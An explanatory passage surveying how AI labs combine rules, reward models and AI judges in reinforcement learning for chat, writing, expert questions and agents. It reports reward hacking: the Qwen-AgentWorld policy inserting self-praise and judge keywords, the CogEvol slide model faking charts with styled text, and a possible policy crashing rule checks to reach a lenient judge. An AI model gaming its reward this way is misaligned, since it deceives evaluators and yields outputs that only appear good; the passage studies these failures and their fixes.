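Other developers use separate reward models for general helpfulness. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a mixture of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Z.ai considers outcome reward models efficient and consistent but easy to hack. It finds generative reward models, in which a language model produces the evaluation, harder to hack but noisier. Z.ai gives no figures to support this view, which fits Liu and colleagues' experiments but not Raychev and colleagues'. It also doesn't say whether people or models supplied the labels.

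*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. StepFun trained the reward model on selected preference pairs and added a length penalty, which reduces the reward for long answers by lowering the reward model's confidence score.

### Creative writing

Moonshot also uses the self-critique reward for creative writing. Its published general criteria cover clarity, natural conversation and a neutral tone without flattery, but not plot, character or originality. When Kimi K2 judges a story, it must therefore rely on its own preferences and any rubric staff have written for that kind of request.

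Moonshot's published rules against tricks ban opening compliments to the user and any sentence explaining why the answer is good. The second ban targets the self-praise that policies learned in several experiments described earlier. Removing one bias from a judge this way may introduce another. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rules also discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the general criteria favour a single clear answer.

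Moonshot samples more randomly early in training, to encourage variety, and less randomly later. This may reduce the kind of repetition that Raychev and colleagues found in their policies' stories. Z.ai found a related problem: training only on model-written answers leads to verbose, formulaic text. It therefore includes answers written by human experts as examples of style and quality.

Kimi K2 scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, and the next-best model in Moonshot's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 72.8%. But an AI judge produced those scores, and Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policies reached about 90% on the same test by using tricks. Votes by people are better evidence, and in July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Those votes covered all kinds of request and reflect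 all of Kimi K2's training, so they can't show that self-judging improved its writing.

### Expert questions

Ye and colleagues at Ant Group chose self-rewarding for medical questions, partly to save time. Scoring with a separate frozen judge took 70–80% of the time in each training step, even though the judge had as many GPUs as the policy. Self-rewarding shortened each step by up to 30% on the same number of GPUs.

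Their best model scored 0.500 on the difficult HealthBench questions, above GPT-5 (0.462) and o3 (0.32). It had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so the higher score doesn't mean it is a better medical model in general. They expect their question-specific rubrics to leave less room for reward hacking than Kimi K2's comparisons, which rely on a limited set of criteria.

Where a correct answer exists, developers often use a model to check whether the policy's answer matches it. In one of the few direct comparisons, StepFun reports that model-based checking on science and mathematics led to results 2.0% better on average than a standard software check over 450 training steps. This may be because software can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Z.ai uses different judge models or checking programs for different subjects and data sources, and each only marks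 answers right or wrong. Moonshot reports using the earlier Kimi K2 to check Kimi K2.5's answers to visual puzzles (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Agents that use tools

AI feedback can filter an agent's training data before reinforcement learning begins. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones, then had models carry out tasks with them in simulated settings. A judge checked each attempt against the task's rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for fine-tuning. For software engineering tasks, Moonshot also ran the code and its tests, because a simulation can mispredict what a program would do.

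During reinforcement learning, Moonshot adds a separately trained judge to look for factual claims unsupported by the material the agent has read. To check whether answers follow instructions, Moonshot uses software for requirements such as length and a prompted judge for those that need interpretation. A further check looks for false statements that an instruction was followed.

With Kimi K2.5, Moonshot extended generative reward models to coding, search and document-making agents. Where a result can be checked, the judge's score supplements the check. For example, if two programs both pass their tests, the judge can favor the one that follows the user's instructions more closely. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make each one harder to exploit. It presents the approach as an extension of Kimi K2's self-critique, but doesn't say whether the current policy still does the judging.

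Research agents need a similar mixture. StepFun uses a language model to match the names and facts found in search tasks, and a rubric judge to mark each requirement of a written report as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the rubric score makes up 50% of the reward, format and citations 20% each, and the use of search 10%. A report with perfect scores on the last three would get 70% of the maximum reward even if it met only 40% of the rubric by weight.

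*AgentOmnia* (2026) sends each attempt to a rule check, a rubric judge or both, depending on the task. If a rule check fails to run, a judge takes over, so that a good attempt doesn't lose its reward because of a software fault. But if the judge is more lenient than the check, the policy could learn to write answers that crash the check, so developers would benefit from monitoring how often the fallback runs.

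### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of reward hacking. The policy is a simulator for training agents. It predicts what the computer would return after an action such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen.

A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Five times the average score gives a value between 5 and 25. For some examples, a program also checks the prediction and gives 25 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The researchers combine the judge and the program in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this is the weighting for a single prediction, the reward is

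$$R = 0.9 \times 5\bar{s} + 0.1 \times 25v$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average rubric score and $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The policy learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

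The Qwen Team responded in three ways. Part of the reward is based on the program's verdict, which praise can't influence. The judge's instructions now require an exact match for content that has only one correct form and allow other content to vary. Software also extracts the prediction before judging, so the judge never sees the policy's reasoning or any praise in it. The team describes these fixes together, so their separate effects are unclear.

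The program's check constrains the score fairly weakly. Under the formula above, failing it lowers the score by 2.5 points, while raising one of the five rubric scores by a point adds 0.9. Praise that raised three of them by a point each would more than offset a failure. The other two fixes may matter more, especially for examples that have no program to check them.

The researchers tried two other rewards. In the first, the judge compared the new prediction and one from the starting policy with the real output, then picked the closer one. Training was slow because the verdict carried little information and became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. The policy barely improved because the judge too often rejected predictions that were nearly or exactly right.

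Rules can be hacked too. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that makes teaching slides. Its reward came 60% from a judge that looks at the slides and 40% from layout rules. The model learned to imitate charts with styled text, because the rules for charts didn't apply to text. The developers went through five versions of the rules, each correcting something the model had just learned to exploit. Whenever the reward changed, they rescored every earlier model, since scores from different versions aren't comparable.

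### How the components fit together

The table shows how three developers divide the work.

| Task | Kimi K2 | GLM-5 | Step 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests | Judge models or checking programs | Rules |
| Following instructions | Software, a prompted judge and a check for false claims | Rules and reward models | Rules |
| General chat and writing | The model compares its own answers | Rules, outcome and generative reward models | Generative reward model with a fixed reference |
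| Agents | Tests for software; a rubric judge selects fine-tuning data | More than 10,000 checkable environments | Language model for search; rubric judge for reports |

All three use checkable results where they can and a learned judge for what rules can't express. They differ most on general chat and writing, where there is no answer key to show which method is best.

Some developers also train separate models and merge them at the end. DeepSeek trains specialists for different subjects with GRPO, then combines their skills through on-policy distillation. Z.ai uses the same technique to recover skills that GLM-5 lost in later stages of training. Despite its name, this doesn't produce a distilled reward model. The new model writes an answer, and an earlier model, the teacher, supplies an advantage for each token:

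$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token gets an advantage of 0.69 if the teacher assigns it twice the probability that the new model does. The teacher provides only the probability that it would have written the answer, not an assessment of whether the answer is good. If a specialist learned to praise its own work because a judge rewarded that, the merged model is likely to learn the habit too, even though this last stage uses no judge.
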